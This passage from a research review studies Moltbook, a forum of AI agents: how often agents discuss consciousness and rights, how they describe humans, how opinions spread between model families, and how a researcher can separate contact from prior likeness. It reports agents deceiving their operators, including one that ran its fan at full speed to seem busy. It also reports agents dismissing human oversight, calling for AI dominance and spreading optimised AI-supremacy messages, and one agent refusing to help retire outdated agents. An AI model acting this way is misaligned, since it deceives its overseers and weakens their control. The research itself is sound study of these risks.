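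The effect on a future commercial model would probably be much smaller. Brach and colleagues trained on forum posts alone. The posts in this dataset contain about 23 million tokens, while developers pretrain models on trillions. Developers may also filter out text from agent forums. But Moltbook posts link to Moltbook more than to any other site, which could lead web crawlers to collect more of it, and other sites may quote its more distinctive phrases.

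If several developers train on the same forum posts, those posts will add to the shared synthetic text that may already make their models alike. If Claude agents wrote most of the posts, a model trained on them would learn mostly from Claude's writing, so the families wouldn't necessarily converge on a midpoint. A later Qwen model, for example, might use Claude's phrases starting with its first post.

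## How positions on consciousness, rights and humans spread or hold

An agent can use another agent's words without sharing its opinions, so the spread of vocabulary doesn't show that positions spread too. Moltbook shows what agents write about consciousness, rights and humans, but rarely which model wrote a given post. Controlled experiments show how known models respond to disagreement, though mostly on other subjects.

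### How often agents discuss these subjects

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues studied 106,136 English posts from Moltbook's first days. A program grouped the posts by title into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers combined into six themes. Another program rated the tone of each post.

| Theme | Share of posts | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.87% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
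| Code and infrastructure | 21.99% | 23.1% | 12.2% |
| Tokens and markets | 18.02% | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Greetings and community | 15.68% | 56.2% | 5.7% |
| Security | 8.04% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Helping humans | 5.40% | 52.8% | 7.6% |

The largest theme is broad, covering both agents that wonder whether they are conscious and agents that describe reading their own diary files or choosing a name. The clustering method also had to assign every title to a theme, including vague ones. The largest theme made up 73% of posts in m/philosophy, 69% in m/consciousness and 32% in m/general. Rights did not form a separate theme.

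Three quarters of the posts on consciousness and identity had a neutral tone, but they may still have taken a position. The sentence "Agents should have legal protection", for example, takes a strong position in a neutral tone.

*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* covers a narrower sample from late February. The sample contains 357 posts and 2,526 replies found by searching Moltbook for words such as "science", "study" and "theory". Identity and consciousness was the largest of the ten topic groups, with 1,208 texts, followed by technical discussion of AI systems (692) and philosophy (409).

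However, the program could not place 867 of those 1,208 texts in any specific topic, so they kept a general label about agents' identity and memory from an earlier round of sorting. Without them, the group has only 341 texts, fewer than technical discussion or philosophy. Agents that discuss science on Moltbook clearly often write about themselves, but it is less clear how often they write about consciousness.

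Only 12 texts formed a topic sceptical of AI consciousness. The program groups texts by subject and wording, so other sceptical replies may be in any topic about minds. The topic closest to rights, AI sovereignty, had 87 texts.

### A scheme for coding stance

To measure agents' positions on consciousness, a researcher has to code each text for the claims it makes, because the share of posts about consciousness rises whether agents claim to be conscious or deny it. The scheme below uses four separate items. For the first three, a text can support the claim, reject it or take no position. The fourth records the role the text gives to humans.

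These two invented posts open with the same sentence but differ on consciousness, rights and humans. Post A reads, "Every reset tears a thread of memory. I feel the tear, so nobody should wipe an agent without its consent. My human and I are working on this together." Post B reads, "Every reset tears a thread of memory. I feel nothing when it tears, and an agent needs no say in it. My human owns these files and can wipe them."

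| Item | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | Supports | Rejects |
| Whether agents are conscious is an open question | Rejects | Rejects |
| Agents deserve rights | Supports | Rejects |
| Humans are partners, owners or opponents | Partners | Owners |

The posts open with the same sentence and share much of their vocabulary, but their positions on consciousness, rights and humans conflict. The only position they share is that the question of consciousness is settled, though their answers to it are opposite.

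Claims about consciousness, rights and humans need separate codes because one doesn't imply another. An agent can think the question of consciousness is open and still support rights as a precaution. In *Prophet bots*, Hyde (2026) quotes a Moltbook agent called Dominus: "I can't tell if I'm experiencing or simulating experiencing". That post treats the question of consciousness as open and takes no position on rights.

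Measuring change also requires counting texts that take no position. Suppose 100 agents claim to be conscious in March and 100 deny it. In April, the same 100 still claim it, but only 20 deny it because the other 80 have stopped discussing it. Among agents that take a position, the share claiming consciousness has risen from 50% to 83%, although none has changed sides.

### How agents describe humans

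In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) examined generalisations about humans in a 9 April export of the Moltbook Observatory Archive, which contains about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents. They searched the posts for sentence patterns such as "humans are", "humans do not" and "why do humans always", and found 17,343 candidate sentences. GPT-5.1 classified 10,943 of these as general claims about humans.

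Just over half of the claims (5,695) described humans without judging their abilities or character, as in "Humans miss people when they are gone." About 85% of these were neutral. The other 5,248 claims judged one of four qualities, and the table shows percentages of this second group.

| Quality | Negative | Neutral | Positive | All judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 53.4% | 5.5% | 9.6% | 68.5% |
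| Autonomy | 8.2% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Morality | 7.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| Friendliness | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| Total | 73.1% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 100% |

Negative judgments of humans' competence made up more than half. One agent wrote, "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory." Others complained that humans are too slow or inattentive to check agents' work. Such remarks don't show whether an agent regards humans as partners, owners or opponents, since people also complain about partners.

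Only about 1% of the posts contained one of these generalisations, so the figures don't mean that Moltbook is mostly hostile to humans. The search patterns also favoured denials such as "humans can't", which were negative more often than other sentences. But the negative judgments came from more than a few accounts, as the ten agents that wrote the most accounted for only 16.9% of them.

The negative share of all the generalisations fluctuated around 40–46% from one ten-day period to the next. It should have risen if agents were persuading each other to think badly of humans. This is only modest evidence against such persuasion, because so many agents joined and left that their turnover could hide a change among those who stayed.

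The labels were fairly reliable. Three students labelled 280 of the items. When GPT-5.1 and the student majority agreed on which quality was being judged, they also agreed in 88% of cases on whether the judgment was positive, negative or neutral. A language model could probably code the fourth item in the stance scheme too, although claims about consciousness are often more ambiguous.

### When commenters agree with a hostile post

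Xu and colleagues also searched for posts that were openly hostile to humans. They found agents sharing ways to manipulate their operators, dismissing human oversight, calling humans obsolete, and calling for AI to dominate or replace them. One agent described running its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner came in, to seem busy. Five commenters joined in, and several shared tricks of their own.

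Xu and colleagues deliberately chose supportive comments, so their examples don't show what share of replies agreed. Some of these comments also offer only weak support. Under a post that called human validation a bottleneck, one comment only restated the post as a log entry. Another agreed that validation causes delays but suggested the real problem might be mistaken expectations about it.

They also checked whether commenters picked up dehumanising words such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used such a word and received comments, 11 had comments that used one too. Five of these commenters had never used one before. They may have adopted the word from the post, or they may have repeated it to object to it.

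Even explicit agreement may be only a habit, since developers train models to be agreeable. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models given opposite sides agreed more and more as the conversation went on. An agent that praises a hostile post might have praised a post with the opposite view just as warmly.

To test whether an agent holds a position or just has a habit of agreeing, a researcher could show it two posts in separate sessions, one attacking human oversight and one defending it. An agent that endorses both has a habit of agreeing, while an agent that endorses only one is more likely to hold a position. The researcher could then ask for its view in a new session, without either post, to see whether the position persists. The archive doesn't allow this comparison because it records only what agents wrote about the posts they happened to read.

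### Public agreement and private answers

Social psychologists distinguish compliance, where people go along with a group in public, from acceptance, where they also change their minds in private. Experiments on conformity usually find more compliance than acceptance, and several studies of language models have found the same. However, *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found more acceptance than compliance.

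In a controlled experiment, ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents were attackers that kept asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer. The share of ordinary agents that ended with the false answer was 0.6% without an attacker, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three.

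With three attackers, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Many agents that had privately switched to the false answer ignored the claim or hedged in the discussion. Counting supportive comments in a thread could therefore underestimate influence as well as overestimate it.

However, each agent still had the last five rounds of the conversation in its input when it gave these private answers. Huang and colleagues also asked agents for their own view rather than a report of the discussion, and the false answers persisted. But they would need to ask again without the discussion in the input to show that the change lasts.

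Resistance varied widely between models. Of two models that each knew 85% of the answers beforehand, one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%, so knowing a fact did not guarantee that a model would defend it. It is uncertain how this applies to consciousness, where a model has no established fact to recall but may have a trained answer.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for the original answer in the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. The questions required an intermediate fact, and in all four models tested, these agents still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. This doesn't mean they secretly believed it, since a model can represent a fact without relying on it.

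The same experiment found that seeing its own earlier answer can help an agent hold its position. When the researchers hid that answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. A Moltbook agent whose input includes its old posts may likewise defend a position it would drop if it saw only the thread.

Instructions can also create a gap between public and private positions. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that 55–65% of GPT-4o mini agents that were assigned a private objection conformed in public, whether the group had 10 agents or 40. But the researchers had told these agents to share their thoughts while fitting in. The result shows that the agents could follow this instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether they would hide their views without it.

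### Majorities from another family

If agents knew which models they were talking to, they might trust their own family more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open models on nine sets of questions, from judging the length of lines to science and logic. Each model saw seven identical wrong answers, labelled as coming from its own group, labelled as coming from another group, or given no group label. The study measured how often the model abandoned its own answer for the wrong one. Without group labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time.

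| How the groups were defined | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed a majority from another family less than half as often as one from their own. The increase for their own family was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models showed one. An arbitrary colour label had a larger effect, so the models were probably responding to belonging to a group rather than to anything they knew about other families.

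The other family was always GPT, so the models may also have distrusted GPT in particular. Telling the models to reason before answering mostly removed the effect of family and halved conformity to an unlabelled majority. Few Moltbook profiles name a model, so agents there usually have no family label to react to. They could still respond to a familiar way of writing, but Soffer and colleagues did not test this because they changed only the labels.

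In a simulated forum in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025), models built for reasoning kept their positions more often than ordinary ones. Size alone didn't predict which models would conform. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that the pressure needed to change an agent's mind depends on the model, the kind of belief, and whether the agent starts out for or against it.

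Researchers often describe such changes with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which was developed for human groups. It treats an opinion as a number and combines the pull of the group with a pull back to where the agent started:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) x_i(0)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, and w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j's opinion, with the weights adding up to 1. Susceptibility, λ_i, runs from 0 for an agent that never changes its opinion to 1 for an agent that always adopts the weighted average of the group's opinions. Suppose an opinion of 0 means that agents deserve no rights and 1 means full rights. An agent starts at 0.2, with a susceptibility of 0.5, in a group whose weighted average is 0.8. Its next opinion is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the group average stays at 0.8, the agent stays at 0.5, because every update gives its starting opinion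 the same weight. A persona file might have a similar effect, since the model rereads it every session.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) applied models of this kind to a group of mixed families, with one agent each from DeepSeek, GPT, Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Some agents influenced the group much more than others. The researchers chose a neutral topic so that prior knowledge would matter little. AI consciousness is a very different topic, because several developers have trained their models to give a particular answer.

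*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) includes newer models. It measures how far agents moved from their assigned starting opinions when they discussed them with peers, and in a control without discussion.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol, no peers | GPT-5.6 Sol, with peers | Claude Opus 5, no peers | Claude Opus 5, with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement from the starting opinion | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
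| Final spread of opinions | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

About half of the movement happened without any discussion, so looking only at the discussions would have made peers seem about twice as influential as they were. Contact still had a large effect on Claude Opus 5. Without peers, all its agents stayed on their assigned side (a score of 1.00), but with peers the score fell to 0.60. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents kept their sides either way.

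Models from the same developer also behaved differently. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted Claude Opus 5 best, while a model in which opinions move towards the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best. So knowing that an agent runs on Claude is not enough to predict whether it will hold a position under pressure.

### Spreading advocacy for AI welfare

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt a cause and pass it on. The causes included whale welfare, AI welfare (the view that AI systems may have morally important interests that deserve protection) and AI supremacy (the view that AI systems should dominate humans). The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve texts promoting each cause, selecting those that spread best. The results therefore show what optimised messages can achieve, not how persuasive ordinary forum posts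 are.

In the first setting, six agents worked together on software, and one of them started committed to a cause. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated that cause at the end. AI-welfare advocacy spread among agents running on most of the models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Support for AI supremacy spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.

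DeepSeek V3.2 was the exception on AI welfare, because its agents didn't record that cause in memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited ability. Limited ability can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek agents did record AI supremacy.

The difference between the two causes suggests that a position spreads more easily when it fits a model's training. Claude, for example, learns to treat its own consciousness as an open question, so it can take up AI welfare without contradicting what it would say alone. But the teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe in detail each ran on a single model, so they don't show how easily a Claude agent could convert a GPT agent.

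In the second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation afterwards, keeping only their files. A converted agent then met a new one, and so on for up to ten meetings. Some messages remained largely intact, but many became weaker as each agent retold them in its own words and mixed them with its default persona. In one chain about AI welfare, the demand for rights disappeared, leaving a general commitment to treat other minds as real. On the stance scheme, the chain moved from supporting rights to taking no position, although the later agents kept some of the same language.

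The researchers asked converted agents questions designed to reveal whether they still supported the original cause. One agent declined to help retire outdated AI agents because its files recorded a commitment to other minds. Its position had lasted beyond the conversation but depended on those files.

Forum posts were much less effective at spreading a cause. On a private copy of Moltbook, the same methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the other posts in the feed weakened the effect. The researchers also found several attempts to spread such messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful. In their experiments, a short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all conversions.

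Whatever cause they promoted, the messages often used the same words, such as "resonance", "nodes", "echoes" and "mirrors", mostly because the model that wrote them tended to use those words. Language about resonance appeared in 29% of the model's first attempts and 22% of the messages that had spread well. Two agents that both write about resonance may therefore support different causes.

### Role-play, persona files and trained answers

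When an agent on Moltbook claims to be conscious, other agents may have persuaded it. It may also be playing a part, following its persona file, or giving the answer its model would give anyway.

Role-play is a likely explanation for much of the religious writing. Hyde describes an agent, RenBot, that founded Crustafarianism, with five tenets and 32 verses, and called it "a practical myth". An agent that replies in the same style may only be continuing the story. Hyde also notes doubts about how far humans directed what the agents wrote. Asking an agent a plain question in a new session would help separate the character's beliefs from the agent's usual answer, as long as its persona file didn't include an instruction to stay in character.

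Operators give their agents different purposes, which can also look like differences of opinion. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six operators passed a set of questions to their Moltbook agents. One agent replied that it posted to make others want to "break out of the digital sandbox". Another preferred specific positions to general claims about AI consciousness. These replies show that agents can have an agenda before anyone on the forum influences them. They don't show where the agenda came from, because a model's account of its own motives may just repeat its instructions.

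A persona file doesn't guarantee that an agent will express the values in it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 personas value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The personas discussed subjects such as retirement and unions in about 3,900 conversations and kept summaries of their earlier conversations. Another language model judged whether each persona expressed its assigned values in its first two conversations, and whether its values drifted over its full history.

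| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and few changed afterwards. In all three models, the most common shift was towards the same values, which emphasised tradition and security. This suggests that the shifts came from a prior the models share rather than from persuasion by particular partners.

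The test probably underestimates the effect of contact, though. The first two conversations already included a partner, so an agent that changed its position immediately would count as failing to express its values, not as drifting. The later measure covered the whole history, including those first conversations, which makes any change look smaller. In a smaller sample, Atif and colleagues found that removing demographic details from the personas raised the first figure to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. Long, detailed personas may therefore control an agent's values less well than short, direct instructions, such as the instruction to act as if conscious, which changed GPT-4.1's views.

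A model's trained answer may also stay the same while its wording changes. Recent Claude models say they don't know whether they are conscious when asked alone, while GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok deny it. In a thread about molting, a Claude agent might write, "I can't tell whether anyone is inside this shell", and a GPT agent might answer, "The shell is empty." Both would be using the forum's metaphor to give their family's usual answer.

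If a GPT agent claims to be conscious in a thread, the claim may depend on the thread or on something in the agent's files. To find out which, a researcher could ask the agent whether it is conscious in the thread, in a new session with its files, and in a new session without them. If the agent says yes in the first two cases but not in the third, the claim depends on its files, and their edit history could show whether the operator wrote the relevant text or the agent saved it after reading the forum.

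## How to separate the effect of contact from prior likeness

The effect of contact is the part of the change in likeness between two model families that happened because their agents read each other's posts. A researcher can measure how alike Claude and GPT posts became on a forum, but not how alike they would have become without contact. Researchers usually substitute a solo baseline, which is what the same models write on the same subjects without having read other agents' posts.

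### Subtracting the solo baseline

Let F be the average similarity between Claude and GPT posts on the forum, and B the average similarity between posts that the same models write alone. If 0 marks the first week and 1 the last, the estimated effect of contact is:

Effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose similarity on the forum rises from 0.42 to 0.54 over ten weeks, while solo similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.47 because OpenAI has released a GPT version that happens to write more like Claude. Similarity on the forum rose by 0.12, of which 0.07 would have happened anyway, so contact accounts for 0.05.

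To produce the solo posts, the researcher gives each model the persona file and forum instructions that its agent had that week, names a subject in one line, and leaves out the feed. If the inputs and model version stay the same, B should vary only by chance, because a model's weights don't change between posts. A larger change in B suggests that something other than contact has changed.

The formula misses any immediate effect of contact. An agent usually reads the feed before it first posts, so F₀ may already include borrowed wording. In the example, forum posts were 0.02 more alike than solo posts in the first week. The agents may have adopted each other's wording right away, or the gap may come from some difference between the forum and the solo test. Comparing forum and solo posts in the last week alone would give a contact effect of 0.07 instead of 0.05.

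Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without contact, similarity on the forum would have changed by as much as the solo baseline did. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, researchers can't test this directly, because they can't observe what later forum posts would have looked like without contact. Instead, they often check whether the two series moved together before the treatment began. Moltbook has no such period, since its agents were reading each other from the start.

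*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) also recommends reporting how far the assumption could fail before the conclusion changes. In the example, the effect disappears if the forum would have drifted by 0.12 without contact, rather than by the baseline's 0.07.

According to the same review, researchers should justify their choice of scale, which can determine whether similarity scores show an effect. If similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.72 in the forum and from 0.40 to 0.48 in the baseline, subtracting the baseline's rise from the forum's gives an effect of 0.04. But both rose by a fifth, so comparing proportional changes gives no effect.

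### Influence and self-selection

Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that records of who interacts with whom generally can't separate influence from self-selection when hidden traits affect both whom people associate with and how they behave. A researcher without solo baselines would face this problem when trying to infer influence from records of who answered whom.

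Suppose two operators write persona files asking for a mournful tone, one for a Claude agent and one for a GPT agent. Both agents end up in m/existential, where the GPT agent answers the Claude agent's posts. In March the Claude agent calls a reset "a small death", and in April the GPT agent does too. The March post is a clue to the Claude agent's persona. Because similar personas brought the agents together, it is also a clue to the GPT agent's persona, which affects what that agent writes in April. One agent's posts therefore predict the other's even if neither influenced the other.

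Controlling for the GPT agent's earlier posts or public profile doesn't separate the effect of contact from prior likeness, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a hidden trait only if that effect is the same in both periods. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that researchers must trade off assumptions about how participants enter the treatment against assumptions about how outcomes change over time. For example, an operator might enrol an agent because it has just written some unusually poetic posts. Its style would probably return to normal even without the forum, and that change could look like an effect of contact.

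The direction of contact isn't conclusive evidence of influence either. If a GPT agent reads a Claude agent that never reads it, influence should run only towards GPT, so a researcher could check whether GPT's posts follow Claude's more closely than Claude's follow GPT's. But Shalizi and Thomas found this kind of asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It appeared because the people others named as friends differed systematically from those who named them, and because the hidden trait affected behaviour differently in different parts of the network.

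A researcher can separate the effect of contact from prior likeness by observing either all the traits that affect agents' behaviour or all the traits that affect which agents meet. On Moltbook, the agents' persona files would show many of the traits that affect behaviour, but they are not public. Much of the information about who meets whom would come from a log of the posts each agent received and the rule that selected them, which are not public either.

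Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that ignores the links between individuals. A researcher randomly splits the agents into two halves and checks whether one half's past posts help predict the other half's next posts, after accounting for the other half's own past posts. The researcher then repeats this over many random splits. Under their assumptions, the average result differs from zero only if there is influence. But the test has little statistical power, and it assumes that an individual's hidden traits affect others only through visible behaviour. On Moltbook, it could also give a false positive if a new heartbeat.md reached some agents earlier than others.

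Researchers can also infer the hidden traits from the network itself, since similar individuals tend to form clusters. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that if the network formed according to either of two standard models, controlling for each member's estimated position gives an estimate of influence that approaches the true value as the network grows. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the method to several networks at once and to nonlinear effects, and applies it to teachers who ask each other for advice.

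Moltbook fits these assumptions poorly. Shalizi and McFowland's proof requires a network that stays fixed during the study, whereas most Moltbook agents leave within weeks. The proof also requires that traits affecting behaviour but not network position be unrelated to that position. A persona file can set both an agent's interests, which affect where it posts, and its tone, which affects how it writes. If operators who choose philosophical interests also tend to choose a solemn tone, this second requirement could fail.

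### Controls for other explanations

Some controls can still rule out particular explanations. For example, a researcher could control for subject by comparing GPT agents' replies to Claude posts about memory with GPT agents' posts about memory in threads where no Claude agent has written.

Shuffling reply partners tests whether an agent's reply resembles the particular post it answered. The researcher pairs each reply with another post from the same submolt, week and subject, and checks whether the real pairs are more alike than the shuffled ones. This is stricter than the method Li, Li and Zhou used, which drew any post from the same day. But it can hide influence that has spread widely. If everyone in the submolt already says "molt", the real and shuffled partners will both contain the word, and the difference will be zero.

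In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li and colleagues used two further controls. They shuffled the dates of posts within each submolt 1,000 times, and in 22 of the 42 submolts the real rise in similarity was larger than every shuffled one. They also subtracted the forum's average embedding from each week's posts to remove changes that affected all of Moltbook, such as a developer's update to a widely used model. Similarity still rose in 32 submolts, and the rise was significant in 21. These controls make chance and forum-wide drift unlikely explanations for the rises in those submolts, but they don't separate influence from a change in who was posting. Subtracting the forum's average could also remove real convergence if the model families became more alike across the whole forum at once.

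Researchers also need to hold the exact model version constant, not just the family. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish between the text of two models from the same developer. The most accurate method was right 92.3% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 62.2% of the time for Qwen's 8B and 14B models, compared with 50% for guessing. If operators moved their agents from Haiku to Sonnet halfway through a study, the change in Claude's average style could be mistaken for an effect of contact.

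When the persona files are known, a researcher can run the same file on Claude and on GPT. Any remaining difference in their solo posts then comes from the model rather than from the operator's taste.

A newly coined word gives the clearest evidence of borrowing, since no model can have learned it in training. "Crustafarian" is a poor choice because a model asked to name a lobster religion might invent it independently. A meaningless string, like the labels in Minegishi and colleagues' experiment, works better. Before planting the word, the researcher should check that the models don't produce it alone. If it appears in none of 3,000 solo posts, the models probably produce it in fewer than 0.1% of such posts. The researcher should then count only uses in threads where nobody else has written it.

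Words and stance need separate tests, such as the coordination measure for words and coded claims for stance. Suppose cross-family similarity in wording rises by 0.05 more on the forum than in the solo posts, while the share of GPT agents supporting AI rights rises from 10% to 12% in both settings. Contact would have changed the agents' wording, but there would be no sign that it had changed the GPT agents' position on rights.

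### Errors in the family labels

All these comparisons by family depend on knowing which model wrote each post. Wrong labels mix posts from different families and make the families look more alike than they are. If the share of wrong labels rises during a study, the families will appear to converge even if no agent changes.

Take two families with equal numbers of posts, and suppose that a share e of each family's posts has the other family's label. If Claude's true average on some measure is c and GPT's is g, the posts labelled Claude average (1 − e)c + eg, and those labelled GPT average (1 − e)g + ec. Subtracting one from the other gives:

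Observed gap = (1 − 2e)(c − g)

The table shows what happens if 60% of Claude posts and 20% of GPT posts contain the word "molt" throughout.

| Label error | "Molt" in posts labelled Claude | "Molt" in posts labelled GPT | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 5% | 58% | 22% | 36 points |
| 20% | 52% | 28% | 24 points |

A rise in label error from 5% to 20% shrinks the observed gap by a third. The distortion is larger when a researcher compares pairs of posts, because either label can be wrong. If the errors are independent, the measured difference between within-family and cross-family similarity is the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The same rise in error then shrinks it by more than half, from 81% of its true size to 36%.

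A researcher who knows the error rate e in each period can correct for it by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2e. In the last row, dividing 24 by 0.6 recovers the true gap of 40 points. Estimating the error rate requires a sample of posts from each period, with the model that wrote each post known for certain.

Labelling errors can also distort the smaller group when families differ in size. In their sample of introduction posts, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,014 agents as Claude and 35 as GPT. If those were the true numbers and 5% of each group received the other's label, about 51 Claude agents would join 33 real GPT agents, so most of the "GPT" group would be Claude.

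Lin and colleagues' labels also cover few agents. Their keyword search labelled 35% of the agents in the sample, and the sample included only 6.1% of all registered agents. Excluding agents labelled only "OpenClaw", less than 1% of registered agents have a family label.

Classifiers that recognise a model from its writing could label many more posts. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) tested them on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models' analyses of political statements. All the models received the same instructions, and Dietrich removed information about their identity from the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right family for 70.4% of texts without examples and 99.6% with examples. A small trained model scored 0.991 out of 1 when choosing between the four families and an "unknown" class made up of Qwen and Llama.

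Dietrich tested that model on statements that didn't appear in its training data, so it couldn't succeed just by linking a subject to a family. A Moltbook classifier would likewise need to be tested on threads and agents that didn't appear in its training data. Goyal and colleagues found that most Moltbook authors had similar styles while a few had extreme ones, and that an individual agent's post length and sentence length varied much less than a Reddit user's. A classifier trained on a few prolific Claude agents could easily learn to recognise their personas rather than Claude.

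Current models can name the developer of the model that wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models stories, news articles and op-eds, one at a time, written by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The classifying models usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Qwen 3.8 for GPT, perhaps because the developers of Kimi and Qwen trained them on Claude's and GPT's output.

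These results suggest that a study of Claude, GPT and Gemini agents could use automatic labels, although nobody has shown that the labels are as accurate on short forum comments written in a persona. A study that included Qwen would be much less reliable, because many Qwen posts would receive the GPT label and the simple correction for label error assumes that mistakes are equally common in both directions.

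Using text-based labels to measure convergence is also circular. If a GPT agent started writing like Claude, the classifier might label its new posts as Claude's. The posts still labelled GPT would be those that hadn't changed, so the researcher would miss the convergence. Labels should instead come from outside the text, for example from operators' records of which model they called.

### Posts that people prompted or wrote

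Human involvement can also make the families look more alike. If people write a share h of the posts in both families, and write alike under both labels, the measured gap between the families shrinks to 1 − h of its true size. A rise in human writing from 10% to 40% would therefore look like a one-third convergence, even if the models had not changed. An operator who only asks an agent to post about consciousness has a different effect, because the operator sets the subject and perhaps the stance, but the model still produces the wording.

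In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Li reasoned that an agent following its timer would post at regular intervals, while an operator's requests would make the intervals irregular. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but scores 1.5. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

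The data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days. The table compares the paper's main version, dated 12 February, with Li's earlier version, dated 7 February.

| Measure | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the data | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts an agent needed to be classified | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Influenced by humans | 36.8% | 54.8% |

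The later figures are better to cite, but they are often misread as shares of the whole forum, although Li could not classify the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts. How much the figures changed in five days also shows how sensitive the method is to the time period and the rules for including agents.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of those occasions would score about 0.87, in the unclear range, with nobody prompting it. If an agent posts every four hours but has one 48-hour gap because the site is down, ten intervals including that gap give a score of about 1.7. Moltbook did go offline during the period, so some of the agents classified as human-influenced may have posted regularly before and after the outage. In the shorter windows that followed the restart, 39% to 48% of agents counted as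 autonomous, compared with 15.3% for the full fortnight.

Li has no posts of known origin, human or autonomous, to test the classification against, and other signs of human involvement don't support it. In the earlier version of the paper, agents with irregular timing had more promotional content and more often belonged to X accounts with no followers, which Li treated as validation. In the revised version, neither content nor ownership was related to timing. Li then argued that the signals measured different aspects of human involvement, which left the shutdown as the main validation.

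The evidence from the shutdown is inconsistent. Everyone had to log their agents in again afterward, and Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours compared with 36.9% overall. But 36.9% is close to the overall share in the earlier version of the paper, while the revised version gives 54.8%. Elsewhere, Li says the share of autonomous agents was high after the restart because they returned before human operators did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the earlier version are about 68 hours apart.

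Li's best-known conclusion is that people drove Moltbook's viral stories, including its claims of consciousness, religion and hostility to humans. Li traced six such themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six agents by timing, three as human-influenced and one as unclear. Four agents chosen at random from all those Li classified would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

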